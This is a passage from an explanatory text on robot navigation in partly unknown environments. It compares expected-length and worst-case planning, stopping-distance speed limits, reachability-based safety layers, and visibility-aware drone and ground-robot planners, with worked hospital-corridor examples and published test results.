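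The hospital robot's choice is much simpler, but it shows how the answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Try the shortcut | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible trip | 160 m | 100 m |
| Worst ratio to the best route in hindsight | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Expected length at p = 0.2 | 64 m | 100 m |

The shortcut's ratio comes from driving 160 m when the best open route was 100 m, and the detour's comes from driving 100 m when the corridor was clear. Mugdal, Tovey and Koenig argue in *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods* that a limit on total travel matters more than the ratio, which measures regret. That seems right for a delivery with a deadline, since a late delivery is no better for the patient if the other route was blocked too. For a robot that makes the same trip all day, the expected length is probably the most useful of the three measures.

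### Putting a price on unknown space

To use the expected length, a robot must estimate what the unknown space contains. In *Map-Based Strategies for Robot Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Stentz (1996) compared optimistic, pessimistic and average estimates on randomly generated fractal terrain, which has rough and smooth patches at every scale, as natural landscapes do.

Average values worked best across small regions. Where averages were not available, the optimistic strategy explored the environment and the pessimistic strategy refined existing paths. A robot that will cross the same ground many times may therefore benefit from making some trips with each strategy.

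Stentz's 1994 example shows how useful an average can be. Given a coarse map of the average traversal cost in each square region, the robot chose the correct side of the central obstruction. The total traversal cost of its journey was only 6% above that of the best route, compared with about twice the best route's cost when the robot used the optimistic map.

This evidence comes from simulated landscapes, where much of the ground is slow to cross and a rough patch adds to the travel time gradually. In a building, a single obstacle can block the whole route. If a locked door fills 1 m of a 40 m corridor, the robot cannot get through, even though 97.5% of the corridor is clear. The planner therefore needs the probability that the robot can get through, which can be very different from the proportion of the corridor that is clear.

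In 2018, Gregory Stein, Christopher Bradley and Nicholas Roy proposed learning that probability from experience. Their planner treats each frontier as a possible way to the goal. A trained model estimates the chance that the goal lies beyond it, the cost of getting there if it does, and the cost of finding out if it doesn't. For the hospital corridor, these might be 0.8, 40 m and 60 m. The planner combines them with the cost of the next-best option:

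0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (60 + 100) = 64 m

This is the earlier calculation, with learned numbers in place of assumed ones. Its value depends on whether the buildings in the training data resemble the one the robot is in. (Neural networks that fill in the missing part of the map itself are a separate technique, covered in a later section.)

### Several robots sharing what they find

A team of robots can also use what one robot finds to revise the routes of the others. Parimi, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty*, studied teams that know which map cells are uncertain but not which of those are blocked. Their system, MAGIC, gives each uncertain cell a probability of being free and links it to those of neighbouring cells. When one robot finds a blocked cell, MAGIC lowers the probability that nearby cells are free for the whole team. This suits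 warehouses, where a fallen pallet or a spill usually covers more than one cell.

MAGIC then sets a price for each step into or out of an uncertain cell. If b is the estimated probability that the step is possible, and D is the length of the shortest way round it, then:

price = b × 1 + (1 − b) × D

In an open room, going around a single step takes 3 steps, so at b = 0.8 that step counts as 1.4 steps. At a doorway whose only alternative is 139 steps long, it counts as 28.6 steps at the same b. The robots therefore accept doubtful cells where a mistake would add only a few steps and avoid them where it would mean a long detour.

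Parimi and colleagues measured the total time robots took to reach their goals. In tests with ten robots on small maps, 30% of the cells were uncertain and about 30% of those were blocked. Compared with a planner that had a complete map, MAGIC took 3.6% longer and optimistic replanning took 9.4% longer. MAPF-IM, an earlier method that adds a fixed penalty for uncertain cells, took 14.9% longer, which suggests that a poorly chosen penalty can be worse than no penalty.

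MAGIC's caution slowed it down when all the uncertain cells were in fact free. In those tests, it took 2.9% longer than the planner with the complete map, while optimistic replanning matched that planner. MAGIC did better with realistic initial probabilities. Giving high probabilities to the cells most likely to be free and low ones to those most likely to be blocked cut total time by 3.4% compared with the reverse.

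With 800 robots, MAGIC's advantage over optimistic replanning shrank to less than 1%. Parimi and colleagues suggest that large teams discover obstacles quickly anyway and leave each other fewer alternative routes. MAGIC's extra computation also caused failures. With 200 robots and one of the underlying planners, MAGIC finished 74% of runs within the limits, compared with 95% for optimistic replanning. With another planner, both methods finished every run.

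The penalty can be too high in long corridors, because it is added at every step. Suppose the hospital corridor consists of 1 m cells, and a single cause, such as a closure for cleaning, gives all of them the same 20% chance of being blocked. The way round any one step is 139 m, so each of the 40 steps counts as 28.6 m and the whole corridor as 1,144 m. The robot would take the 100 m detour, although the expected length of trying the corridor is only 64 m. A similar effect may explain why MAGIC did worse than optimistic replanning on a large warehouse map when the uncertain patches were very small. Parimi and colleagues point to conservative detours in narrow aisles.

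### Blocked and dangerous are different outcomes

All the calculations so far assume that an obstacle only makes the robot stop and take another route. In the model that Mugdal and colleagues analyse, a robot that tries to enter a blocked cell stays where it is and learns that the cell is blocked. In MAGIC's simulations, the robots observe neighbouring cells without error before they move. Koenig says explicitly that the guarantee of reaching the goal requires the space to be "safely explorable". A flight of steps going down violates this condition, because a robot that discovers the steps by driving onto them falls and cannot replan.

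The corridor calculation can include danger as a probability q of harm on the trip, with a penalty of C metres. The expected distance for trying the shortcut, including the penalty, becomes 40 + 120p + qC. At p = 0.2 this is 64 + qC, so the detour is better once qC exceeds 36.

Under this limit, even a small chance of serious harm outweighs the distance saved. If the chance of a fall is 1 in 1,000, the detour is better when a fall is worse than 36,000 m of extra driving. At the 54 m per minute used earlier, that is about 11 hours, and a robot that has fallen down a flight of steps could easily be out of service for longer. If the robot knew that the corridor was never blocked, the shortcut would save 60 m, and the limit would rise only to 60,000 m, or about 18 and a half hours.

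The chance of harm, q, is also much harder to measure than p. A few dozen trips would give a rough idea of how often beds block the corridor, but a robot would need about 3,000 trips without an incident to show with 95% confidence that q is below 1 in 1,000. If the harm is to a person on the steps, converting it into metres of driving is hard to defend.

The usual alternative is a rule that the planner may not break, even to take a shorter route. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018), for example, states that a robot should never take an action that leads to an inevitable collision state with respect to any part of the environment it has not observed. An inevitable collision state is a position and velocity from which every possible action ends in a collision. A robot that follows the rule can always stop or turn aside, whatever the unobserved space contains.

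For the hospital robot, this means keeping a retreat path through floor it has already observed. The 160 m figure depends on the robot being able to drive the 30 m back to the junction along this path. It could not do so if a door locked behind it, or if the corridor were too narrow to turn round in and it could not reverse safely.

If the robot has a retreat path and a sensor that can detect a drop, it can respond to the steps as it would to a bed across the corridor, by stopping, going back and taking the long route. Both obstacles then count toward p, and the length calculation applies again. q then includes only the hazards that the sensor misses or detects too late. Unlike the chance of being blocked by a bed, the chance of detecting the steps too late depends on speed, because the robot can stop before the top step only if its braking distance is shorter than the stretch of floor it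 can see.

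## Limiting speed to what the robot can see

When a robot detects a step, it needs room to react and then room to brake. If it travels at speed v, starts braking t seconds after the hazard comes into view and slows down at a rate a, it covers vt + v²/(2a) before it stands still. To be sure of stopping in time, it must keep this within d, the length of floor ahead that it has observed to be free:

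vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest speed the robot can use:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

A robot that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 2 m/s² can travel at up to about 3.9 m/s when the next 5 m of floor is known to be clear, and about 2.3 m/s when only the next 2 m is. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so each extra metre of clear floor raises the limit by less. Doubling the clear floor from 5 m to 10 m raises the limit only to 5.8 m/s.

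At its usual 0.9 m/s, the hospital robot would stop within half a metre on these figures. If it braked at a gentler 0.5 m/s² to avoid tipping its load, it would need 1.1 m. Both distances are much shorter than a laser scanner's range, so the rule would rarely slow this robot on an open stretch of corridor.

However, d must be the distance at which the sensors can detect the specific hazard. A scanner at shin height may detect a wall 20 m away but never detect a flight of steps going down. If a camera tilted towards the floor detects the drop only from 0.8 m, a robot that brakes gently from 0.9 m/s will go over the edge. It would have to slow to about 0.75 m/s beforehand to stop in time.

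Many US states apply a version of this rule to human drivers, who must be able to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead", the stretch of road they can see is clear. Britain's Highway Code gives similar advice, and its typical stopping distance at 30 mph is 23 m (9 m for thinking and 14 m for braking). Many drivers still take blind crests too fast to stop within the distance they can see, usually without harm because the road beyond is usually clear, and a robot could take the same risk.

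### Why the unseen part could contain anything

The argument against gambling rests on the inevitable collision states introduced in the previous section. A robot moving at 4 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop, even with no reaction time. If it is 3 m from a wall that spans the corridor, a collision is already certain. In a wider space it might still be able to swerve, in which case it would not be in an inevitable collision state.

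Suppose the robot can see only 3 m ahead and has no information about what lies beyond. If a wall stands just past that point, the robot will detect it too late to avoid hitting it.

In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone prove that any safe driving policy must follow the rule from the previous section. They call a policy safe if it never causes a collision in any environment consistent with what the robot has observed so far. In one such environment, all the unobserved space is solid. A robot moving too fast to stay within observed free space would crash there, so its policy is not safe, however unlikely that environment is.

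This is a strict standard, since it accepts only a collision probability of zero, and walls don't usually stand just out of view. Janson and colleagues answer with the example of a robot whose stopping distance at top speed is longer than its sensor range. Even if the robot has good reason to think the way is clear, it cannot check this before it is too late to stop. (Some planners accept a small, learned probability of collision instead, which a later section covers.)

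A robot that follows the rule cannot always match the travel time of one with a complete map. Janson and colleagues therefore propose a fairer benchmark, a hypothetical planner that has the complete map but must, at every step, avoid inevitable collision states as judged from what the robot's sensors have revealed so far. They prove that no safe policy can do better than this planner's best route, and that a safe policy that guesses the environment correctly can equal it.

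Suppose a robot with a top speed of 6 m/s and a sensor range of 5 m crosses an empty 40 m hall. If we ignore the time it takes to speed up, a robot with a complete map needs 6.7 s. The benchmark, which is the best safe policy, is limited to 3.9 m/s and needs 10.2 s. A policy that needs 11 s takes 65% longer than the robot with the map, but only 8% longer than the benchmark. A longer-range sensor would therefore help this robot much more than a better planner.

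The policy that Janson and colleagues derive starts from a guess about the unseen space, which could come from an old map, a trained model or plain optimism. The software plans the fastest route through the guessed map, taking into account what the sensors would reveal along the way if the guess were right. The guess affects only the route. The check for inevitable collision states on the robot's next move uses only what the robot has observed, so a bad guess can waste time but cannot cause a crash.

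Exact planning would take far too long, so the working version takes shortcuts. It checks only whether the robot can stop by braking straight ahead, to the left or to the right, which errs on the cautious side. It also plans to a temporary goal just beyond the frontier.

They simulated a car-like vehicle on 500 random maps of hallways 1.2 m wide. They compared the safe policy with a method by Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy that learns collision probabilities, and trained that method on 50,000 sample hallways. The safe policy never collides, by design. The learned method matched the safe policy's travel times only with a collision probability of about 5%. When they tuned the learned method for fewer collisions, its travel times rose well above those of the safe policy.

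Janson and colleagues attribute this result to planning ahead for what the vehicle will see. In a simulated maze, the vehicle swung wide before corners, although nobody had programmed it to. This lengthened its path but revealed the next hallway sooner, so it could go faster. However, the simulations assumed perfect sensors, and each plan took between 0.5 and 1.3 s to compute, which is a long time for a vehicle moving at several metres per second.

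### Keeping a backup trajectory

A robot can cope with slow planning if it always has a backup trajectory, a stored motion that brings it to a safe halt inside known-free space. The simplest way to have one is to plan only through known-free space and end every plan at a standstill. But when a plan is short, having to stop at the end limits the robot's speed throughout, so it slows down earlier than it needs to.

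The drone planner in *FASTER* avoids this by computing two trajectories in each planning cycle:

1. A route search finds the shortest path to the goal that avoids known obstacles.
2. The planner fits a fast trajectory to the next part of that path, through both known-free and unknown space.
3. It finds where this trajectory enters unknown space and works back to the last point from which the drone could still brake in time. At that point, v²/(2a) is just under the remaining distance.
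4. From there, it plans a backup trajectory that stays in known-free space and ends in a stop.
5. The drone commits to the fast trajectory up to the branching point, followed by the backup.

Normally, the next cycle finishes before the drone reaches the branching point. By then the map has grown, so the new branching point lies further ahead and the drone never flies the backup. If the planner finds no solution or runs out of time, the drone follows its committed trajectory to a stop, so slow computation reduces speed without making the flight less safe.

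The proof of safety is by induction. The first committed trajectory lies in free space. Each later one is either a new trajectory inside known-free space or the previous trajectory, which is still free if nothing has moved. The proof therefore assumes a static world and a map without errors.

In one simulated test, a drone approached a corner at 4.8 m/s. On the section it would actually fly, it reached 6.0 m/s with FASTER and 5.1 m/s with a planner confined to known-free space. Both were safe. In another test, an obstacle was just behind a corner and the backup was removed, so the drone committed to the whole fast trajectory. The table gives the number of flights without a crash.

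| Top speed | With backup | Without backup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 m/s | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 8 m/s | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five flights per setting is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. When the obstacle appeared, the drone still had time to replan at 4 m/s but not at 8 m/s.

Across ten simulated forests, FASTER took 29 s on average to reach the goal, while the same team's earlier planner, which kept its local trajectories inside known-free space, took 61 s. In a simulated office, FASTER cut the flight time from 30 s to 21 s, even though the drone entered a room, had to turn back and flew slightly further overall. Some of the gain probably comes from other changes, since FASTER also divides its trajectories into segments differently. The forests were also fairly easy because, at the speeds allowed, the drone needed only a few metres to stop and its simulated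 camera had a range of 10 m.

Real drones using FASTER flew among poles and cardboard boxes at up to 7.8 m/s, and a wheeled robot reached its top speed of about 2 m/s. An external motion-capture system measured their positions, so these tests don't show how well the method works when a robot's position estimate is wrong. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a backup doesn't help the drone see hidden obstacles sooner.

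### Treating unseen space as an obstacle

FASTER's safety depends on its own planner. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a separate safety layer that works with many kinds of planner. The layer uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating the states from which a robot can stay out of danger indefinitely. A state includes the robot's position, heading and speed.

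Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle in state x, counted as negative inside an obstacle. The method gives each state a value V(x), the smallest l the robot will encounter from then on if it steers and brakes as well as possible while disturbances, such as wheel slip, push it in the worst possible way. The states with positive V form the safe set, from which the robot can avoid every obstacle.

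For a robot driving straight at a wall a distance p away, without disturbances, the best action is to brake fully. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works out the value for this case:

V = p − v²/(2a)

This reaches zero when the braking distance equals the distance to the wall. The stopping rule, without its reaction time, is therefore a simple case of reachability. Reachability also covers vehicles that the stopping rule doesn't fit, such as fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air and need room to turn.

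In most other cases V has no formula, so software computes it on a grid of states. The software first sets V equal to l everywhere. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best value the robot can be sure of reaching a moment later, or with l if that is lower, until the values stop changing.

Bajcsy and colleagues use this in unmapped buildings by treating everything the sensors have not yet covered as an obstacle. Inside the safe set, the planner has full control. At the edge of the set, a safety controller takes over and applies the action that raises V fastest, which steers the robot away from the danger or slows it down, and then returns control to the planner. As the sensors reveal more free space, the safe set expands and the robot can go farther.

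After each new view, Bajcsy and colleagues keep the old values and update only the newly free states and their neighbours, spreading outwards until nothing changes. In their simulations, this took 0.6 to 1.2 s, while recomputing the whole grid took 21 to 52 s on average. The faster method erred on the side of caution, unnecessarily leaving at most about 0.5% of states out of the safe set. The robot can keep using the old safe set during the update because, in a static building, new observations of free space only enlarge the set.

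In a simulated building, a planner based on a neural network drove the robot into a door that blocked most of its view when it ran without the safety layer. With the layer, the robot turned on the spot to see more before going through. In a physical test with the same planner, a small wheeled research robot called a TurtleBot hit a chair without the layer but reached its goal when the layer was on. The team had mapped the room beforehand and revealed to the robot only the part within the camera's view, so the test left out the delays and errors of live mapping.

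Bajcsy and colleagues report computing times but not travel times, so it is unclear how much the layer slowed the robot down. The layer intervened more often with a camera than with a laser scanner that covered all directions, because the camera's narrower view left more of the surroundings unseen. They also acknowledge that the safe set can be rather conservative early in a trip, when the robot has seen little of the building.

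### People who may be hidden

The methods so far assume that nothing moves. A person behind a corner breaks this assumption, because floor that the robot has observed to be free may not stay free. If someone just out of view could walk towards the robot at speed w, they would keep walking for the t + v/a seconds that the robot takes to react and brake. To have stopped by the time they meet, the robot needs:

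vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a) ≤ d

If a person approaches head-on at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, the robot's speed limit with 5 m of clear floor drops from 3.9 m/s to about 2.7 m/s. The table gives the limits for other distances and for a cyclist at 5 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking.

| Clear distance | Nothing moves | Person at 1.5 m/s | Cyclist at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
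| 2 m | 2.3 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 3.9 m/s | 2.7 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| 10 m | 5.8 m/s | 4.4 m/s | 2.5 m/s |

People can also come out from the side, so a robot turning a corner needs a two-dimensional version of this calculation. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) bases its version on reachable sets, which contain all the places a hidden person could have reached by a given time.

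The robot first compares neighbouring laser readings. Where the measured distance jumps between two readings, an object is hiding the space behind it, and the line of sight between the readings marks the boundary of the hidden region. The software assumes that a person could be standing anywhere on this boundary and could move in any direction at up to a chosen top speed. After one time step, the places the person could have reached form a narrow capsule around the boundary, and the capsule widens with each further step.

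The planner then looks for a trajectory that ends in a stop and, at each step, stays outside that step's capsule, which is wider than the one before. The robot carries out the first step, scans again and replans. If the planner finds nothing better, the rest of the old plan is still valid, because a new scan can only narrow down where a hidden person might be.

In simulation, an ordinary planner, which ignored hidden regions, cut close to the corner, while OA-MPC took a wider turn. Raising the assumed speed of hidden people from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s made the robot stay further from hidden regions. OA-MPC took an average of 37 ms to compute each step, compared with 23 ms for the ordinary planner. Firoozi and colleagues then ran both planners on a TurtleBot with a second moving robot hidden behind a corner. The ordinary planner collided with the second robot, but OA-MPC did not.

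The assumed speeds were well below normal walking pace. In the corner simulation, the hidden person moved at up to 0.5 m/s and the track was 1 m wide. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s could cross that track in two-thirds of a second, so the capsules would soon fill it. The robot would then have to approach the corner slowly enough to stop before reaching them.

### Does worst-case reasoning make robots crawl?

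The main objection to worst-case reasoning is that someone could be about to step out of any doorway, so a robot that allowed for this would hardly move.

For obstacles that stay still, the evidence suggests that good planning can remove much of the delay caused by limiting speed. FASTER roughly halved the flight times of an earlier planner while still guaranteeing that the robot could stop, and the policy of Janson and colleagues was as fast as a learned method that collided about 5% of the time. The delay is a stronger objection when people may be hidden. Firoozi and colleagues don't report travel times, so their experiments don't show how long the delay would be, but the formula gives a rough estimate.

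At 0.9 m/s, the hospital robot needs 1.6 m of clear floor to allow for a person walking towards it, and it has that along most of a corridor. But if the 100 m route passes 20 open doorways, and each cuts the clear distance to 1 m over 2 m of travel, the robot has to slow to about 0.5 m/s beside each one. This adds around 40 s to a trip that would otherwise take 111 s. The delay matters on a busy day, but the robot still averages about 0.7 m/s.

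A car beside a row of parked vehicles has to drive more slowly. A pedestrian hidden 1.5 m from its path could walk in front of it within a second. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car is guaranteed to have stopped by then only if it drives at about 15 km/h or less. If the pedestrian might run at 3 m/s, the limit drops to about 4 km/h.

A planner can assume that hidden road users obey traffic rules. It could then ignore, for example, the possibility of a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street. Firoozi and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, who calculated where hidden cars could emerge if every driver obeyed the law. Firoozi and colleagues object that this approach doesn't work for all maps. It also leaves the robot unprotected against drivers who break the rules.

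Hospitals don't have traffic laws for pedestrians, so someone has to choose the top speed to assume for people the robot can't see. Assuming 1.5 m/s covers people walking, but not a nurse running to an emergency at 3 m/s. Assuming 3 m/s would lower the robot's own speed limit from 2.7 to 1.8 m/s when it has 5 m of clear floor.

A planner can also accept some collisions, provided the robot is not at fault. OA-MPC allows a capsule to reach the robot if the robot has stopped by then. Firoozi and colleagues reason that a person who walks into a stopped car is unlikely to be seriously injured and is at fault. Every planner needs some allowance of this kind, because none can stop people from walking into a parked robot.

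The assured-clear-distance rule is more lenient. US courts generally excuse a driver when something suddenly enters the lane from the side, even if the car is still moving when it hits. Under that standard, the car beside the parked vehicles could go much faster than 15 km/h without being at fault, but it could badly hurt a pedestrian who stepped out. Requiring the robot to have stopped by the time of any contact is therefore a better basis for a safe speed here than fault, and a slow hospital robot can meet that requirement.

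Even this standard has exceptions. Stopping in front of a hospital bed that staff are pushing at speed might cause a collision, and some robots need help to start again after they stop.

### Learned reachability

Reachability calculations are slow because every extra variable in the robot's state multiplies the number of grid cells. Derajić puts the practical limit for grid methods at roughly five or six variables. Much recent work therefore uses neural networks to approximate the safe set.

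Derajić collected 2,500 local maps in a simulated warehouse and added rotated and mirrored copies to make 20,000. A conventional solver computed V for each map, and a neural network learned to predict V from the map. The network took about 2 ms for a new map, compared with 1 to 2 s for the solver. The robot's planner then required every plan to end inside the predicted safe set.

Derajić tested this in ten obstacle layouts with a real delivery robot that drove at a constant speed, so it could avoid obstacles only by steering. When the planner looked only 0.5 s ahead, the robot failed in all ten layouts if it checked just the distance to obstacles, but succeeded in eight if it also used the learned safe set. With 3 s of look-ahead, it succeeded in seven layouts using distance alone and nine with the safe set added. The network had been trained only on simulated maps.

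A learned safe set can be wrong, however. For a simulated robot of this type, the network wrongly classed 1.6% of all states in the validation data as safe. Some of Derajić's later networks predict only how much to subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle. In the wall example, this amount is the braking distance. The networks' design prevents this amount from being negative, so they never class the inside of a known obstacle as safe. They can still underestimate the braking distance and class a state as safe when the robot can no longer stop in time.

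Other researchers apply learned reachability directly to camera images and other sensor data. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) does this for a simulated walking robot, because an image doesn't directly give the physical quantities that ordinary reachability needs. Bajcsy also co-wrote *Uncertainty-aware latent safety filters for avoiding out-of-distribution failures* (2025), which covers situations unlike those in the training data.

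Derajić's safe sets also differ from those of Bajcsy and colleagues in covering only obstacles that the sensors have already detected. Derajić assumes that the robot will be able to avoid any other obstacle once it comes into view, and notes that this depends on the sensors' range, field of view and update rate, and on the robot's speed. Anyone who deploys such a robot still has to check that assumption. In Derajić's model, the constant-speed robot travels at 0.5 m/s and has a minimum turning radius of 2 m, so it can avoid a wide wall straight ahead only if the wall comes into view more than 2 m away.

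## Gathering evidence before entering

A speed limit protects a robot only if its sensors cover the space it is about to enter. If the hospital robot has one forward-facing camera and reverses out of the corridor, driving slowly won't stop it from hitting a trolley behind it. A drone that climbs while its camera points at the horizon has the same problem. These robots have to plan where to point their sensors as well as where to go.

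### Look before you sweep

Goretkin, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2019), in *Look before you sweep*, propose a simple rule: a robot may move its body only through space that its sensor has already observed to be free. They have in mind a household robot with a reliable map of the walls and the refrigerator, but no record of the toys, bins and chairs that people leave around. The planner optimistically assumes that the map is complete when it chooses a route. However, each step must keep the whole body clear of known obstacles and inside space that the robot had seen before the step began:

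S(qᵢ, qᵢ₊₁) ⊆ v₀ ∪ V(q₀) ∪ … ∪ V(qᵢ)

Here S is the region the body sweeps when it moves from one pose to the next, V(q) is the region visible from pose q, and v₀ is the space known to be clear at the start.

A slow robot that sees equally well in all directions can follow this rule by taking short steps. The rule is much harder to follow with a narrow view, because turning swings the robot's corners through space beside and behind it. The robot's own body or load can also block its view. Many humanoid robots cannot see the floor directly in front of them, and one carrying a large box may see only a narrow cone on either side of the box.

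In one example, a square robot 1 m across has a 30° field of view and must turn a corner into a hallway. It swings wide and rotates back and forth, so that the camera covers each patch of floor before the body crosses it. In another, the robot must enter a narrow hallway backwards and has no room to turn round inside. It drives in camera-first to look, backs out, turns round and reverses in.

An ordinary route planner would never produce that second path, because visiting the same spot twice would serve no purpose. Here the robot knows more when it returns, so the planner must track what the robot has seen as well as where it is. The number of combinations grows very quickly. A direct search through them solved the corner problem in under 10 s but found no solution to the reversing problem in more than two hours.

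Goretkin and colleagues' practical planner works backwards from the goal. It plans a path that may break the visibility rule and marks the unseen space this path would sweep. It then searches for a path that obeys the rule and leads to a place from which the robot can see some of that space. If no such path exists, it treats the viewing place as a new goal and repeats the procedure. One version solved the reversing problem in 23 s with a 50° field of view and in 2.4 s with a 350° view. The wider view also shortened the robot's path from 14.3 m to 11.4 m.

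The rule prevents collisions only if the robot knows its exact position and nothing moves into space it has already checked. *Visibility-Aware Mobile Grasping in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that earlier planners rely on the second assumption. Its method instead keeps directing the robot's gaze at the space its body is about to move through, with weights that depend on the planned velocity.

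### SCOPE: certifying the whole volume

A drone can turn left and right to aim its camera, but it cannot hover while tilted back to inspect a hatch in the ceiling. SCOPE, the drone planner that combines an optimistic route with movement only through observed space, was designed for this case.

In the simulated tests, the drone's map consists of 10 cm cubes. The drone's safety volume extends 0.5 m horizontally from its centre and 0.3 m above and below. SCOPE certifies a position only if every cube in the surrounding box is known to be free, which here means 11 × 11 × 7 = 847 cubes.

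The planner then works as follows:

1. It finds a route to the goal that avoids known obstacles but may cross unknown space.
2. It follows this route to the first uncertified position. The unknown cubes in the box around that position are what the drone needs to see.
3. It searches for viewpoints from which the whole box fits within the camera's range and field of view. These may be to one side of the drone or behind it.
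4. It sends the drone to the viewpoint with the cheapest path through certified space.
5. If an obstacle hides part of the box, it picks one of the remaining unknown cubes and looks for a viewpoint for that cube alone.
6. If the drone can reach the useful viewpoints only through uncertified space, it makes one of them a temporary goal and starts again from step 1. It remembers failed attempts, which prevents it from going round in circles.

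Yuan and colleagues ran 100 simulated tasks, 20 in each of five settings, with a camera that covered 90° in each direction to a range of 5 m. They compared SCOPE with their own versions of three earlier planners. CPA-search requires the drone to have seen its future positions, but not the full volume its body needs. FOV-FMT\*-search requires each movement to lie within the camera's view. OmniPlanner-TR keeps to observed free space but doesn't work out which observation would unblock the route.

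| Planner | Goals reached | Goals reached without entering risky space |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, search path only | 100 | 90 |
| SCOPE, with smoothed trajectory | 100 | 85 |
| CPA-search | 79 | 1 |
| FOV-FMT\*-search | 51 | 11 |
| OmniPlanner-TR | 51 | 51 |

"Risky" means the safety volume overlapped a known obstacle or unknown space by more than a rounding error. OmniPlanner-TR avoided this on every successful trip, but it usually got stuck below openings in ceilings. In a four-storey building with openings 1.5 m wide, it reached none of its 20 goals.

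SCOPE's search path entered risky space in ten tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a simulator fault that made some cubes flicker between free and occupied. At each flagged point, the drone was at least 0.33 m from any real obstacle. Smoothing the trajectory can also take the drone slightly outside certified space. The safety proof covers the search path, but it covers the smoothed trajectory only if the software checks that trajectory before flight.

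SCOPE usually plans the next observation in advance so that the drone can fly through the current viewpoint without stopping. In the four-storey building, this cut the average mission from 276 s to 219 s, although the path grew from 134 m to 153 m. The full system rarely needed temporary goals, using them ten times in that building and never in the other settings.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that SCOPE will reach the goal if its search can generate a sequence of viewpoints that makes reaching it possible. The proof assumes perfect sensing and unlimited planning time. They flew a real drone in four scenarios, including a narrow stairwell, but these flights were demonstrations without statistics.

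### FLAP: penalties for not looking

FLAP, the other drone planner from the opening section, calculates trajectories without certifying anything. It adds penalties for failing to look and weighs them against flight time, smoothness and other goals.

The software finds where the route leaves known-safe space and fits a flat boundary there. It then picks a point slightly beyond the boundary for the drone to observe, because part of the drone's body would already be in unknown space when its centre reached the boundary. The software penalises the trajectory if this point is out of range, outside the field of view or visible only at a very shallow angle.

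The software sets the penalty by comparing the drone's braking distance, plus a safety margin, with the distance to the boundary. If the drone has plenty of room to brake, there is no penalty for not looking yet. The penalty rises as that room shrinks, so the drone must slow down or get a proper view.

FLAP also reserves a short part of the flight for looking. The software chooses when this part starts, favoring an early start. If the map near the boundary hasn't changed by the time this part ends, the software treats the observation as failed and replans. This check matters because the penalties account for the sensor's field of view but not for obstacles that may block it.

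Zhang and colleagues tested FLAP in a simulated winding corridor, using a laser scanner that sees in every horizontal direction but only within a limited vertical angle. A drone tips forward to accelerate, which can point such a scanner at the floor. They compared FLAP with SUPER, which keeps a backup trajectory, and with a version of FASTER that limits how far the drone may tip. The table gives average flight times over ten flights per setting.

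| Vertical view | FLAP | FASTER version | SUPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 41 s | 44 s | 42 s |
| 30° | 52 s | 55 s | None finished |
| 10° | 70 s | 86 s | None finished |
| 0.2° | 156 s (6 of 10 finished) | None finished | None finished |

At 10°, FLAP's route was 12 m longer than the FASTER version's because it took detours to look, but its average speed was about 40% higher. At 0.2°, the scanner covers little more than a flat slice, which breaks the unknown space into fragments. Zhang and colleagues explain that the software therefore misjudged the boundary and sometimes found no valid trajectory, which triggered an emergency stop.

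With a forward-facing camera in the same corridor, FLAP took 40 s, RAPTOR took 48 s, and a cautious planner that stopped at each viewpoint took 75 s. When the goal was directly above an obstacle, the cautious planner arrived safely but inefficiently, the FASTER version got stuck underneath, and RAPTOR collided.

The sensor's mounting angle also affected how the drone flew. One real drone carried a scanner that could see 52° upwards but only 7° downwards. After crossing a high wall, it had to keep pulling back to see the space below, so it descended in waves. When the team tilted the scanner forward by 15°, the drone could turn to view the lower space and approached the goal faster.

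Neither team tested its planner against the other's. FLAP's flight times are impressive, but its penalties don't limit the chance of a collision. SCOPE's strict rule seems the better starting point near people, provided the software checks the final trajectory.

### How many scans are enough?

Once a cell is labeled free on the map, both planners rely on that label. If the sensor is noisy, a single scan may not justify it. Taking four scans at every position would waste time where the first scan is clear, and four may still be too few elsewhere.

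Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, let the evidence determine the number of scans. Their simulated robot moves one cell at a time on a grid of 0.5 m cells and can see up to five cells away. Each scan gives every visible cell a reading Z, which averages +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. Random noise with a known standard deviation σ blurs the readings. The evidence for each cell starts at 0, and each scan adds to it:

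new evidence = old evidence + 2Z/σ²

This is the log-odds update for a sensor of this type, starting from even odds. The software certifies a cell as free once its evidence falls to −ln(1/α) or below, where α is the error allowance for that cell. The allowances for all cells on the map add up to 0.05.

A 512 by 512 map has 262,144 cells. If the cells share the allowance equally, each gets about 1 in 5.2 million, and each cell's evidence must fall to about −15.5. A free cell's evidence falls by 2/σ² per scan on average, so it needs about 3 scans at a noise level of σ = 0.6, where the average drop is 5.6, and about 12 at σ = 1.2, where it is 1.4.

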